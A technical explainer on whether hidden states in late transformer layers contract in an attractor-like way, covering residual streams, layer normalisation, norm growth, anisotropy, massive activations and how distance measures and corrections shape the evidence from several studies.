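# Attractor-like contraction of hidden states in late transformer layers: the evidence

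## Hidden states, layers and three meanings of contraction

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates this vector in a fixed series of steps called layers. GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied model, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, while Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state, and the sequence of these states from the first layer to the last is its trajectory.

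Several research groups have reported that these trajectories behave as if they had attractors. Depending on the study, this means that the states for prompts with the same meaning end up close together, that small differences fade with depth, or that a state drifts back after an experimenter perturbs it. Each of these findings needs its own kind of evidence. The vocabulary comes from dynamical systems theory, which studies what happens when a rule is applied to a state repeatedly. A transformer fits that theory only in part.

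### From token to prediction

The model first looks up a starting vector for each token, the embedding, and then runs the vectors through its layers. A layer has two parts, or blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a weighted sum of vectors derived from the states of other tokens. The MLP block, a small feed-forward network, works on each token by itself. Neither block replaces the hidden state. Each computes a vector and adds it, so that for one token

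$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + f_l(h^{(l)}),$$

where $h^{(l)}$ is the hidden state after layer $l$ and $f_l$ is the sum of what the next layer's two blocks add. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all blocks so far, and an output stays in the sum unless a later block adds its negative. This default matters for contraction. If a layer adds the same vector to two hidden states, the difference between them stays exactly as it was. The difference shrinks only if the blocks add something that cancels part of it.

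Before a vector enters a block, the model normalises a copy of it. In the form that Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) give in *The Transformer Cookbook*, layer normalisation is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta.$$

Layer normalization subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. A tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, $h$ and $2h$ give the same result, so a block responds to the direction of a hidden state, not its length.

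Engineers call this arrangement pre-norm because the normalisation comes before the block. The original transformer used post-norm, which normalises the sum after each addition. Yang and colleagues say pre-norm is now standard because training is unstable under post-norm. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) derived that gradients, the derivatives that guide training, keep roughly the same size from layer to layer in a pre-norm model. However, hidden states can lengthen exponentially with depth, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes, and that growth alone alters measured distances.

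After the last layer a pre-norm model normalises once more. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product is one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h^{(L)})\big).$$

Llama 3 has this final normalisation too, according to *Peri-LN* (2025), a comparison of places where a transformer can normalise.

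Most studies follow only the last token of a prompt. Language models of this kind use causal masking, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The last position is therefore the only one with access to the whole prompt, and its final hidden state is used to predict the next token. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026) uses the last token for this reason, because it studies how a vector added at one layer changes the output. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) instead averages over all the tokens of a prompt to keep prompts of different lengths comparable. An average can hide differences between individual token states. If one prompt has the token states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and another has (0, 1) and (0, −1), both averages are (0, 0), although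 no state of one prompt is near a state of the other.

The closeness of two hidden states depends on how distance is measured. Raw distance is the Euclidean distance between the two unscaled vectors. Angular distance is the Euclidean distance after each vector is scaled to length one. Many papers use cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the vectors. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) points out that cosine and Euclidean distance rise and fall together for unit vectors; the square of the angular distance is $2(1-\cos\theta)$.

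Hidden states contract when the distance between them decreases from one layer to a later one. A report of contraction is hard to interpret unless it specifies which distance was measured, because raw and angular distance can disagree. For example, the hidden states (1, 0) and (2, 0) have the same direction, so a block receives the same normalised input from both and adds the same vector, say (0, 1). The states become (1, 1) and (2, 1). Their raw distance is still 1, but their angular distance has risen from 0 to about 0.32 radians.

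### Attractors, basins and contraction mappings

An attractor, in the usual sense, is a set of states toward which a system carries all states that start near it. The exact definition uses a map $f$ from a space of states to itself, applied repeatedly. The mathematician John Milnor's lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) give the standard conditions. A state $x$ belongs to the basin of a set $A$ if its orbit $f(x), f(f(x)), \dots$ eventually enters and stays in every neighbourhood of $A$. The set $A$ is attracting if $f$ maps it onto itself, if states that start close enough to it remain close at every later step, and if some whole neighbourhood of it lies inside the basin. None of these conditions implies another. Milnor also warns that evolutionary biologists had misread the word as suggesting that something pulls orbits toward the attractor, when it only describes where typical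 orbits go.

Mathematicians disagree on which conditions an attractor must meet. In *On the Concept of Attractor*, Milnor (1985) compared several definitions and proposed one that does not require stability. One example is the map $f(\theta) = \theta + 1 - \cos\theta$ on a circle. Every point converges to $\theta = 0$, but a point just past 0 first travels all the way around the circle. So even in the exact theory, a small push away from an attractor can grow before it dies away.

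A contraction mapping meets a stricter condition. For some number $k$ below 1, it must satisfy

$$d(f(x), f(y)) \le k\, d(x,y)$$

for every pair of states. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeating such a map on a complete space carries every starting state to one and the same point. A system with several attractors therefore cannot be a contraction mapping on its whole space. Milnor's notes contain a simple case, the map $f(x) = x^2(3-2x)$. Between 0 and 1, every start below 1/2 goes to 0 and every start above 1/2 goes to 1. The starts 0.49 and 0.51 lie 0.02 apart; after one step the gap is about 0.03, and it widens until one of them has gone to each end. A network with a separate attractor for each concept or answer would have to resemble this map, with differences that shrink deep inside a basin and grow at its edge.

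### Where a transformer departs from the theory

These definitions all assume one map and unlimited repetition. An ordinary transformer is a non-autonomous system, meaning that the map changes at every step, because each layer has its own weights. Layer 21 may scatter a set that layer 20 maps onto itself. A few models do repeat one block, and this objection does not apply to them. For non-autonomous systems, the theory offers the pullback attractor instead. *Asymptotic behaviour of dynamical systems with plastic self-organising vector fields* (2018) explains that one finds it by starting the system at earlier and earlier times and looking at where it is now. This is not possible in a transformer, which cannot start before its first layer.

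A transformer's forward pass also has few steps, with only 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B. This makes it a finite-time system, which *A new concept of local metric entropy for finite-time nonautonomous dynamical systems* (2014) defines as a system whose time runs over a bounded set. A basin is defined by what happens after enough steps, but an experimenter can only compare distances at one layer with distances at a later one and cannot observe a limit.

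Language models apply the same network repeatedly when they generate text. Jaca and colleagues distinguish the vertical trajectory of one token across layers from a horizontal trajectory, which follows the newest token's state at a fixed layer during generation. They report signs of chaos in the horizontal direction, where slightly different starting embeddings lead to trajectories that abruptly diverge. This finding does not show whether differences shrink across the layers of a single pass.

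Finally, the formula $f_l(h^{(l)})$ leaves out the other tokens, although attention makes a token's next state depend on the states of the tokens before it as well as on its own. Nettasinghe and Joseph handle this with a "frozen-context" map, in which they vary the last token's state and hold all the others fixed. They can do this because causal masking prevents the last token's state from affecting earlier tokens. The result is a well-defined map from the last token's state to its next state, but the map is different for each prompt. The trajectories of two prompts can therefore meet even if neither map is contracting.

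"Attractor-like" is therefore a looser claim than "attractor", and its meaning varies between papers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, apply it to states in Llama 3.1 8B that tend to move back toward their original position after being displaced, and also use the term "pseudo-attractor". Pandey and colleagues use it to mean that related prompts cluster, and the two papers have little evidence in common.

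### Three claims under one word

Contraction can refer to three different claims. *Convergence of inputs* means that different prompts with the same meaning or the same output move closer together with depth. *Shrinking of small differences* means that, for one prompt, two nearby hidden states move even closer together. *Recovery from a displacement* means that a hidden state that someone has moved a noticeable distance returns toward the trajectory it would otherwise have followed.

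Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, move from one meaning of contraction to another. They observed that prompts about the same concept, such as questions about Gandalf and about Mount Doom, lie close together at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B even though they share few words. From this convergence, they hypothesize that the layers act as contractive maps toward an attractor for each concept. To support this, they fit a separate affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) for each concept and apply it several times to imitate the passage from layer 0 to the layer where the prompts cluster. But the fitting procedure allows only contractive matrices, so a good fit cannot show that the layers themselves contract.

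An example in the plane shows how far the claims can come apart. Let prompts A and B have the same meaning, with last-token states $a_l$ and $b_l$ of two numbers each. One can write the frozen-context map of prompt A as

$$g(h) = a_{l+1} + D(h - a_l), \qquad D(0) = 0,$$

where $h - a_l$ is the offset of a state from A's trajectory and $D$ turns it into the offset one layer later. Prompt B has a map of the same form around its own trajectory. The two trajectories determine whether A and B converge. The behaviour of $D$ close to zero determines whether small differences shrink, and its behaviour farther out determines whether a displaced state recovers. One can choose them independently:

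| What one layer does | Distance from A to B | Offset of length 0.1 | Offset of length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moves from (0, 4) to (0, 1), B from (0, −4) to (0, −1); offsets stay the same | 8 → 2 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 2 → 2 |
| A moves from (0, 1) to (0, 4), B from (0, −1) to (0, −4); offsets halve | 2 → 8 | 0.1 → 0.05 | 2 → 1 |
| A stays at (0, 1), B at (0, −1); the length of an offset becomes its square | 2 → 2 | 0.1 → 0.01 | 2 → 4 |
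| A stays at (0, 1), B at (0, −1); offsets longer than 1 shrink to length 1, shorter ones stay | 2 → 2 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 2 → 1 |

In the top row, the prompts converge because each context shifts its own state, while a disturbance to either state persists in full. One kind of contraction implies another only under extra conditions. If A and B followed the same map, and it shrank all distances, they would have to converge. Likewise, if small differences shrank at every point between a displaced state and the original trajectory, the displaced state would have to approach the trajectory. Measurements on the trajectory alone do not establish that differences shrink at the points in between.

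The key evidence for convergence of inputs would be related prompts approaching one another more than unrelated prompts do at the same layers. If all prompts draw together equally, the effect has nothing to do with meaning. It also counts against the claim if related prompts keep their distance while unrelated ones move away, but a common kind of index cannot distinguish this case from convergence. Pandey and colleagues use such an index, subtracting the average distance within a category from the average distance between categories. If the distance within rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the distance between rises from 0.5 to 1.0, the index rises from 0.1 to 0.5, although the related prompts have moved apart.

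Convergence also cannot hold for all inputs, so anyone who claims it has to specify which inputs they mean. The same paper compares the hidden states of words such as "bank" in a river context and a savings context, and reports that in GPT-2 Small the two states start almost together and end 5.6 times as far apart. The plot's caption mentions "mock data", which leaves the number in doubt, but some separation must occur in any model that distinguishes the two senses.

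Evidence on small differences comes from a single prompt and a tiny change to one hidden state. The tool for it is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in a layer's output for a tiny change in its input. From the residual update it is

$$J_l = I + \frac{\partial f_l}{\partial h},$$

so blocks that do not respond to a change pass it on at exactly its old size. Changes that leave the layer shorter than they entered support the claim, and changes that leave it longer count against it. One layer can do both, in different directions, so a result for a few directions does not carry over to the rest. A cluster of prompts at some layer is no evidence either way.

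Testing for recovery requires an intervention, in which the experimenter shifts or replaces a hidden state, runs the remaining layers, and compares the result with the undisturbed trajectory. A shrinking raw distance between the two is evidence for recovery, while a constant or growing one is evidence against it. Angular distance alone is weaker evidence, because adding the same long vector to two states makes them point in similar directions without changing the offset between them. An unchanged prediction is also inconclusive, because two final states that differ only in length give the same scores after the last normalisation, however far apart they are.

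### Which layers are late

"Late" here means roughly the last third of the layers, which is layers 9 to 12 of GPT-2 Small and about 22 to 32 of Llama 3.1 8B. This cutoff is a convention, but some measurements support it. Fernando and Guitchounts measured how far the hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B moves at each step and found that this distance rises most steeply in the last third of the model. Pandey and colleagues set the boundary a little later and call the last quarter "output preparation".

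By this standard, much of the attractor literature concerns earlier layers. Chytas and Singh describe clusters in Llama 3.1 8B that appear at layer 18 for literature and layer 19 for programming languages, both too early to count as late. Their clusters for fictional worlds and natural languages appear at layers 24 and 27, which do count. Pandey and colleagues find convergence that begins at the midpoint of the network. Fernando and Guitchounts report attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers.

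The final layer needs separate analysis from the other late layers. Its output goes straight to the last normalisation and the unembedding, and no later block can change it. Prompts that call for the same next token must produce similar scores at that point, so convergence that appears only in the final layer may reflect this requirement rather than how earlier layers treat differences between prompts.

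## How norm growth and anisotropy distort measured distances

The raw distance between two hidden states depends on their lengths and the angle between them, and both change as a transformer runs. Hidden states get longer with depth (norm growth), so the raw distance between two states can rise even as the angle between them shrinks. Hidden states also tend to share a few directions, so even unrelated ones have high cosine similarity (anisotropy). This can make angular distances fall even when the states retain every difference between the inputs.

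### One identity and two examples

For two hidden states $a$ and $b$ at an angle $\theta$, the law of cosines gives

$$|a-b|^2 = |a|^2 + |b|^2 - 2|a||b|\cos\theta.$$

Subtracting $2|a||b|$ from the first two terms and adding it to the last turns this into

$$|a-b|^2 = (|a|-|b|)^2 + 2|a||b|(1-\cos\theta).$$

The first term on the right comes from the difference in length and is zero when the lengths are equal. The second comes from the difference in direction, multiplied by both lengths. Since $2(1-\cos\theta)$ is the square of the angular distance, the raw distance between two states of equal length $r$ is $r$ times their angular distance. If $r$ quadruples, the raw distance shrinks only if the angular distance falls below a quarter of its old value.

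Suppose two states each have length 10 and their cosine is 0.5, and some layers later they each have length 40 and their cosine is 0.9. Their angular distance has fallen from 1.0 to 0.45, but their Euclidean distance has risen from 10 to 17.9. Someone measuring cosines would therefore report convergence, while someone measuring Euclidean distances would report divergence.

If a layer adds the vector (0, 0, 30) to the orthogonal states (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0), their difference does not change, so the raw distance stays at 14.1. But each state now has a length of 31.6, most of which comes from the shared vector. The cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.9 and the angular distance falls from 1.41 to 0.45, although the layer has removed nothing that distinguished the two inputs.

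The examples have more in common than they seem to. For states of equal length,

$$\tan(\theta/2) = \frac{|a-b|}{|a+b|}.$$

In the first example, the difference $|a-b|$ grew 1.8-fold while the sum $|a+b|$ grew 4.5-fold. In the second, the difference stayed constant and the sum grew 4.4-fold. A falling angle between two states means that their shared component has grown faster than their difference, which can happen even while the difference grows.

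### Norm growth

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, ran 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia text through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. At each layer, they measured the distance from each prompt's last-token state to its nearest neighbours among the other prompts, from the first to the 64th. All these distances grew with depth. The lengths of the states grew in a similar pattern, while the average cosine between states hardly changed. By the identity above, longer states at constant angles are enough to explain the larger distances. Raw distances between the states of arbitrary prompts therefore do not shrink with depth in these models, so any raw contraction must be specific to certain prompts or certain layers.

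In the later layers, distances to far neighbours grew slightly faster than distances to near ones, so the nearest prompts ended up relatively closer. This is weak evidence of clustering. Schulte and Rügamer left the last layer out of most of their plots because the states they recorded there had already passed through the final normalisation. In any study that includes these states, a jump at the end of the curve may come from the normalisation rather than the last layer.

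Reports of norm growth in other language models go back to at least 2023. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) finds that states lengthen by a factor of 1.11 per layer in GPT-2 Small, 1.08 in Gemma-2 2B and 1.33 in Qwen3 8B. At these rates, raw distances stay constant only if angular distances shrink at every layer by a tenth in GPT-2 Small and by a quarter in Qwen3 8B.

The growth follows from the way layers add to the residual stream. If a layer adds the update $u$ to the state $h$, then

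$$|h+u|^2 = |h|^2 + |u|^2 + 2\,h\cdot u.$$

When updates are independent, the last term averages to zero. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that $L$ independent updates of length one add up to a state of length about $\sqrt{L}$. For 32 updates, that length is about 5.7, compared with 32 if they all pointed the same way. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) accordingly attributes norm growth to updates that have a component along the current state.

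Late updates do have such a component. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared each layer's update in Llama 3.1 70B with the state it was added to, on ten grade-school maths problems. In much of the first half of the network, the cosine between the two was negative, so the updates partly erased the existing state. Around the middle, the cosine became positive, and later updates mostly strengthened the state. The updates also became much smaller relative to the state there, although they grew again in the last few layers.

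*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) repeated these measurements on short stories about family relations, with models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families. As before, updates in most models were nearly orthogonal to the state in the middle layers and increasingly aligned with it in later layers. Phi-1 was the main exception, and its trend appeared reversed. The plots omit the first quarter of the layers and the final layer, so the replication does not cover the last step before the output.

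Fernando and Guitchounts found that the hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B moves farthest per step in the last third of the model. They measured the absolute length of each step, while Csordás and colleagues divided it by the length of the state, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. A step can get longer and still shrink as a fraction of a state that grows faster. Fernando and Guitchounts also found that most entries of the hidden state keep their sign as they grow, as one would expect if later layers mainly extended the state along its existing direction.

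An update parallel to the state changes its length but not its direction. If every state lengthens by 10 percent along its own direction, all raw distances grow by 10 percent and angular distances stay the same. Aligned late updates could therefore increase raw distances without making any two inputs easier to tell apart. But the cosine between update and state is not enough to tell whether this happens, because if all states already share a long common vector, an update along that vector also counts as aligned, and it lowers angular distances, as in the second example.

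### Anisotropy

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures how strongly the states at one layer share a direction in two ways. The first is the average cosine between randomly paired states, and the second is the length of the mean state divided by the mean length of the states. If all states have the same length, the square of the second measure equals the average cosine over all pairs, so an average cosine of 0.81 means that the mean state is 90 percent as long as each individual state.

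Kawin Ethayarajh documented the effect in 2019 in the early language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 models from five families on sentences in ten languages. At the layers where the languages overlapped most, the average cosine between random states ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across models. A cosine of 0.95 between two prompts would be evidence of similarity in the model with the 0.86 average, but of dissimilarity in the model with the 0.99 average. Schulte and Rügamer found lower averages between last-token states, about 0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and about 0.8 in Pythia 6.9B. A cosine therefore has to be compared with a baseline from the same model, layer and kind of token.

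Models with high average cosines can also have quite different geometries. In the comparison by Holmström and colleagues, the multilingual model XGLM 4.5B had an average of 0.90, but 1,702 directions were needed to account for 98 percent of the variance among its states. Qwen3 8B had an average of 0.99 and needed only two. The states in both models share a long common vector, but XGLM's vary around it in many directions, while Qwen3's vary mostly within a plane.

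In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) published figures from a real model that show the effect in the second worked example. They averaged each vocabulary token's hidden states over many contexts. For every layer, they reported the length $m$ of the mean of these averages and the typical distance $s$ of a token's average from that mean. The average dot product between two tokens' averages is $m^2$ and their average squared length is about $m^2+s^2$, so a typical cosine is roughly $m^2/(m^2+s^2)$. The last column below uses this formula.

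| State | Length of the mean | Distance from the mean | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, after layer 8 | 67.0 | 53.7 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2, after layer 11 | 166.3 | 78.6 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2, after layer 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2 2B, after layer 17 | 154.4 | 101.4 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2 2B, after layer 25 | 361.4 | 222.1 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2 2B, after layer 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.70 |

Over the last third of GPT-2, the angular distance between two typical tokens falls by more than half, from 0.88 to 0.41, while their raw distance roughly doubles. The angle shrinks because the vector they share grows nearly six-fold, much faster than the differences between them. Someone who looked only at cosines would find strong late-layer convergence among arbitrary words. In Gemma-2, the shared vector and the spread around it grow at the same pace, so raw distances nearly triple and angles end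 where they began. These figures describe averages over contexts. Individual states scatter more widely, so their cosines are lower than those in the table.

Researchers disagree about what causes anisotropy. An early explanation was that natural text contains many rare tokens, and the training objective keeps pushing their representations in one consistent direction until all states drift together. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this on models that read characters or bytes and so have few rare symbols. These models were also anisotropic, some more than ordinary token-based models, as were most of the speech and vision transformers they tested. They then added a common vector of varying length to random inputs and passed them through a single untrained transformer block with BERT's initial weights. At every length,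 the average cosine similarity was slightly higher between the outputs than between the inputs. They concluded that the attention mechanism tends to produce anisotropy.

In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) reported a set of isotropic transformers from the Pythia family as counterexamples to the claim that transformers are inherently anisotropic. They also found that training tunes the final layer normalisation of the large Pythia models toward isotropy. This need not conflict with the average cosine of 0.8 that Schulte and Rügamer measured in Pythia 6.9B, because Schulte and Rügamer excluded the states after that normalisation. Both results would hold if the shared vector persists through the layers and the final normalisation suppresses it. The average angle between states would then widen abruptly at the last step, even though no layer had added new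 differences between inputs.

Both effects act on all inputs alike, which matters more for the question of contraction than which side is right. If an untrained block can raise the average cosine similarity, a rise in similarity between two prompts with the same meaning is not by itself evidence that the model has grouped them by meaning.

### Massive activations

Part of the shared vector sits in very few entries. According to Adler and colleagues, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few dimensions dominate similarity measures while contributing little to a model's behaviour. Sun and colleagues (2024) called the extreme cases massive activations. The working definition in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) is a single entry of a hidden state with an absolute value above 100 and at least 1,000 times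 the layer's median. Such entries occur in the same few dimensions for almost any input, often at the first token of a text or at delimiters such as full stops and line breaks, and their values barely depend on what the text is about.

One large shared entry can bring the cosine similarity of two otherwise unrelated states close to 1. For example, if two states with 4,096 entries both have 3,000 in the same position and independent random values of 1 or −1 everywhere else, their cosine similarity is about 0.9995, even though the Euclidean distance between them is about 90. The ratio of 3,000 is realistic, since Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues measured 3,200 in Pythia 12B.

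The effect also varies with depth. In Pythia, massive activations are largest in the middle layers and much smaller in the first few layers and the last one or two. If the large entry in the example shrinks from 3,000 to 30 and nothing else changes, the cosine drops from 0.9995 to 0.18. Massive activations can therefore make hidden states appear to converge on the way into the middle layers and to diverge just before the output.

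Studies that follow only the last token avoid much of this distortion, unless the prompt ends in a delimiter. Averaging over all the tokens of a prompt avoids less of it, because the average includes the first token. In a 20-token prompt, a single entry of 3,000 in the first token's hidden state still adds 150 to the average, far more than any ordinary entry.

### What the next block reads

The argument for angular distance is that normalisation makes a block respond to the direction of a hidden state and not to its length. If raw distances grow only because all states get longer, the growth doesn't affect the next block. The fall in angular distance in the second worked example does affect the next block. After scaling to length one, the two inputs are 0.45 apart instead of 1.41, so a block with fixed weights will respond less to the difference.

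But the learned scale $\gamma$ and the block's weights can undo this rescaling. In the second example, the states scaled to length one are (0.316, 0, 0.949) and (0, 0.316, 0.949). A $\gamma$ of (3.16, 3.16, 0) turns them into (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are orthogonal again and as far apart as they were before the shared vector was added. No later computation could recover the difference between the states if the layers had actually cancelled it.

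Trained models use this freedom at least to some extent. *LayerRoPE* (2026) examined 16 language models and found that both the size and the direction of $\gamma$ change systematically with depth. Each block therefore receives a reweighted version of the hidden state, with weights that differ from layer to layer, and the plain angle between two hidden states leaves out this reweighting. The distance between the states after the next block's own normalisation, including $\gamma$, would be closer to the difference that block receives.

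Massive activations make the choice even harder. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), one coordinate can grow very large without much changing what the next block computes. But Adler and colleagues warn that a dominant coordinate sets the scale by which normalisation divides every other coordinate, so a small relative error in it disturbs all of them. The two claims are compatible if the dominant coordinate is nearly constant across inputs and the learned weights have adapted to its usual value. An experiment that changes this coordinate no longer meets those conditions.

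Raw distance is the better measure of whether layers remove differences between hidden states, because it falls only when layer updates cancel part of the difference. Angular distance better reflects whether later blocks treat two inputs more alike, though only approximately. A fall in both is much stronger evidence of contraction than a fall in angular distance alone. If angular distance falls while raw distance stays constant, that is the characteristic sign of a growing vector shared by both states. The length of a state also affects derivatives, because normalising a longer state shrinks small changes to it more.

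### Corrections and what they remove

The most common correction is centring, which subtracts a layer's mean state from every state. This removes shared vectors like the one added in the second example. If the mean over many prompts is (0, 0, 30), the centred states are orthogonal again. Godey and colleagues cite earlier work in which centring made language-model representations almost perfectly isotropic. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of tools that decompose hidden states into separate concepts, centring also removed the bias from dimensions that are large on all inputs. Centring does not change raw distances, because the mean cancels in $(a-m)-(b-m)$.

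Centring can remove too much when the mean comes from the prompts under study. If all of them converge on one state, the mean is that state, and subtracting it leaves only small residues that may point in any direction. Subtracting this mean also forces cosines down. For $n$ centred states of equal length, the average cosine between pairs is always $-1/(n-1)$, so the centred states of two prompts are exactly opposite, regardless of the prompts' content. A mean from a large and varied set of other texts avoids both problems.

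Ranking neighbours may be safer than comparing cosines. Holmström and colleagues computed an index of how often a state's five nearest neighbours come from other languages, with and without centring. Centring changed the index, which runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.003 on average across the 21 models. A shared vector compresses the angles between states but largely preserves their order.

Another remedy is to divide the distance between related states by the average distance between unrelated states at the same layer, which removes any growth or shrinkage common to all states. In the first worked example, suppose the cosine between unrelated states of the same lengths rises from 0 to 0.8. Their raw distance rises from 14.1 to 25.3, and the related pair's rises from 10 to 17.9. The ratio is 0.71 both before and after, so the related pair has not converged relative to the others, even though its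 cosine rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

However, the ratio cannot detect a contraction that affects every input equally. It also falls when related states stay the same distance apart and unrelated ones move further apart, a weakness it shares with the index of Pandey and colleagues. Both distances therefore need to appear alongside the ratio.

Whitening centres the states, then rescales them along each principal direction so that all directions have the same variance. Results from Holmström and colleagues give a reason to do this. In several models, two directions held 98 percent of the variance at the layers where languages seemed to merge. A classifier using only the high-variance directions could not tell the languages apart, but one using only the remaining directions identified them with 96 to 99 percent accuracy. A distance dominated by the two large directions would have suggested that the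 model had discarded the language of the text.

Whitening gives those small directions equal weight, but it does the same for directions that contain only noise. It also requires more states than dimensions, which means over 4,096 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. Whitening each layer separately makes the average squared distance between two independent states $2d$ at every layer, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This removes any overall contraction or expansion, so only comparisons between groups of prompts remain meaningful.

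Dropping the outlier dimensions is less drastic. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues cite evidence that deleting massive activations can break a model, but fixing them at their average values can leave it working. Variation in these entries mostly does not affect the computation, which justifies ignoring them when comparing two inputs.

The effect of outlier dimensions differs between models. Adler and colleagues built a method that predicts the average state of each token layer by layer, and tested it with the outlier dimensions fixed at their average values, 10 of 768 in GPT-2 and 14 of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine between predicted and true centred states at the last layer rose from 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2 but fell from 0.72 to 0.71 in Llama 3.1 8B. Fixing these dimensions also removes any real differences between inputs in them, and the cutoff for an outlier is arbitrary. It does not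 remove a shared vector that is spread over hundreds of ordinary dimensions.

The last correction compares a trained model with an untrained copy that has random weights. This separates the effects of training from those of the architecture, such as the slight rise in cosine that Godey and colleagues saw in an untrained block. Their block came from BERT, which normalises after each addition, so the effect may differ in size in current pre-norm models. Subtracting the baseline can also remove real contraction that the architecture causes. The comparison also misses distortions that arise during training. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found no massive activations in Pythia at initialisation, so an untrained Pythia would give a baseline without them, and the high cosines they cause in the trained model would look like learned convergence.

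## Observations: prompts that share a topic or an output

One prompt asks for the name of the German physicist with the wild hair, and another asks who first developed general relativity. The prompts share few words, but a language model should continue both with "Einstein". In its simplest form, the attractor hypothesis predicts that their hidden states start far apart and end up in the same region, along with those of every other prompt that leads to "Einstein".

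The two prompts in the example call for the same next token and are about the same man, so their states could be converging because of the shared output or the shared topic. If states converge by topic, those for prompts about Einstein's life should converge even when the continuations differ. If they converge by output, the layers are grouping prompts by the model's upcoming output. Any model must do this to some extent at its final layer, because similar predictions need similar final states. The two studies that most directly describe attractors for meanings both group their prompts by topic.

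### Grouping prompts by topic

Pandey and colleagues ran 150 prompts through GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but their evidence for convergence comes from only 30 of them, ten each for animals, vehicles and emotions. The examples they print are single words, such as "cat", "ferry" and "grief". At each layer they computed their convergence index, the mean distance between categories minus the mean distance within them. The index was near zero in the early layers, began to rise at the midpoint, and peaked at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen2.5. When they shuffled the category labels, it peaked at only 0.02 or 0.03.

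The index peaked at layers 9 to 10 of 12, 17 to 19 of 22, and 23 to 24 of 28, so the effect is in the late layers. It weakened before the output. If the output layer alone produced the grouping, the index should be highest at the end.

It is less clear whether anything converged. Pandey and colleagues define the index with raw distances, but for the results they first scaled every state to length one, which gives angular distances. This scaling removes the effect of norm growth but not that of anisotropy. The index can also rise while related prompts move apart. A value of 0.41 could come from distances of 0.2 within categories and 0.61 between them, or from 0.9 and 1.31, and they report only the difference.

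The shuffled labels show that the categories are related to the geometry, but they don't show why. Emotion words are abstract nouns, and vehicle words follow the same verbs and prepositions as one another. A model that has just read "ferry" or "sedan" will predict similar next words. The index may therefore reflect grammar or output as much as topic. A stronger control would compare the emotions with abstract nouns from unrelated topics. Pandey and colleagues also shuffled the order of the layers, but that would destroy any trend with depth, whatever its cause.

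The size of the index is also surprising. Many models have a massive activation at the first token, and in a one-word prompt that token makes up much or all of the average. If these three models have one too, all 30 prompts should have nearly parallel states in the affected layers, and the index there should be close to zero. Anyone who repeats the measurement should check for this effect first.

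The same study also found a result that points the other way. The two states of an ambiguous word such as "bank" moved apart by a factor of 4.9 in TinyLlama, 5.1 in Qwen2.5 and a reported 5.6 in GPT-2, compared with 1.1 for unambiguous words. The exact numbers are doubtful, because the caption mentions mock data and the GPT-2 figures are inconsistent. The distances in the text, 0.11 at the start and 0.67 at the end, give a factor of 6.1, while the caption gives 6.5. The direction of the effect is plausible, but it doesn't help to choose between topic and output, because the two senses of "bank" differ in both.

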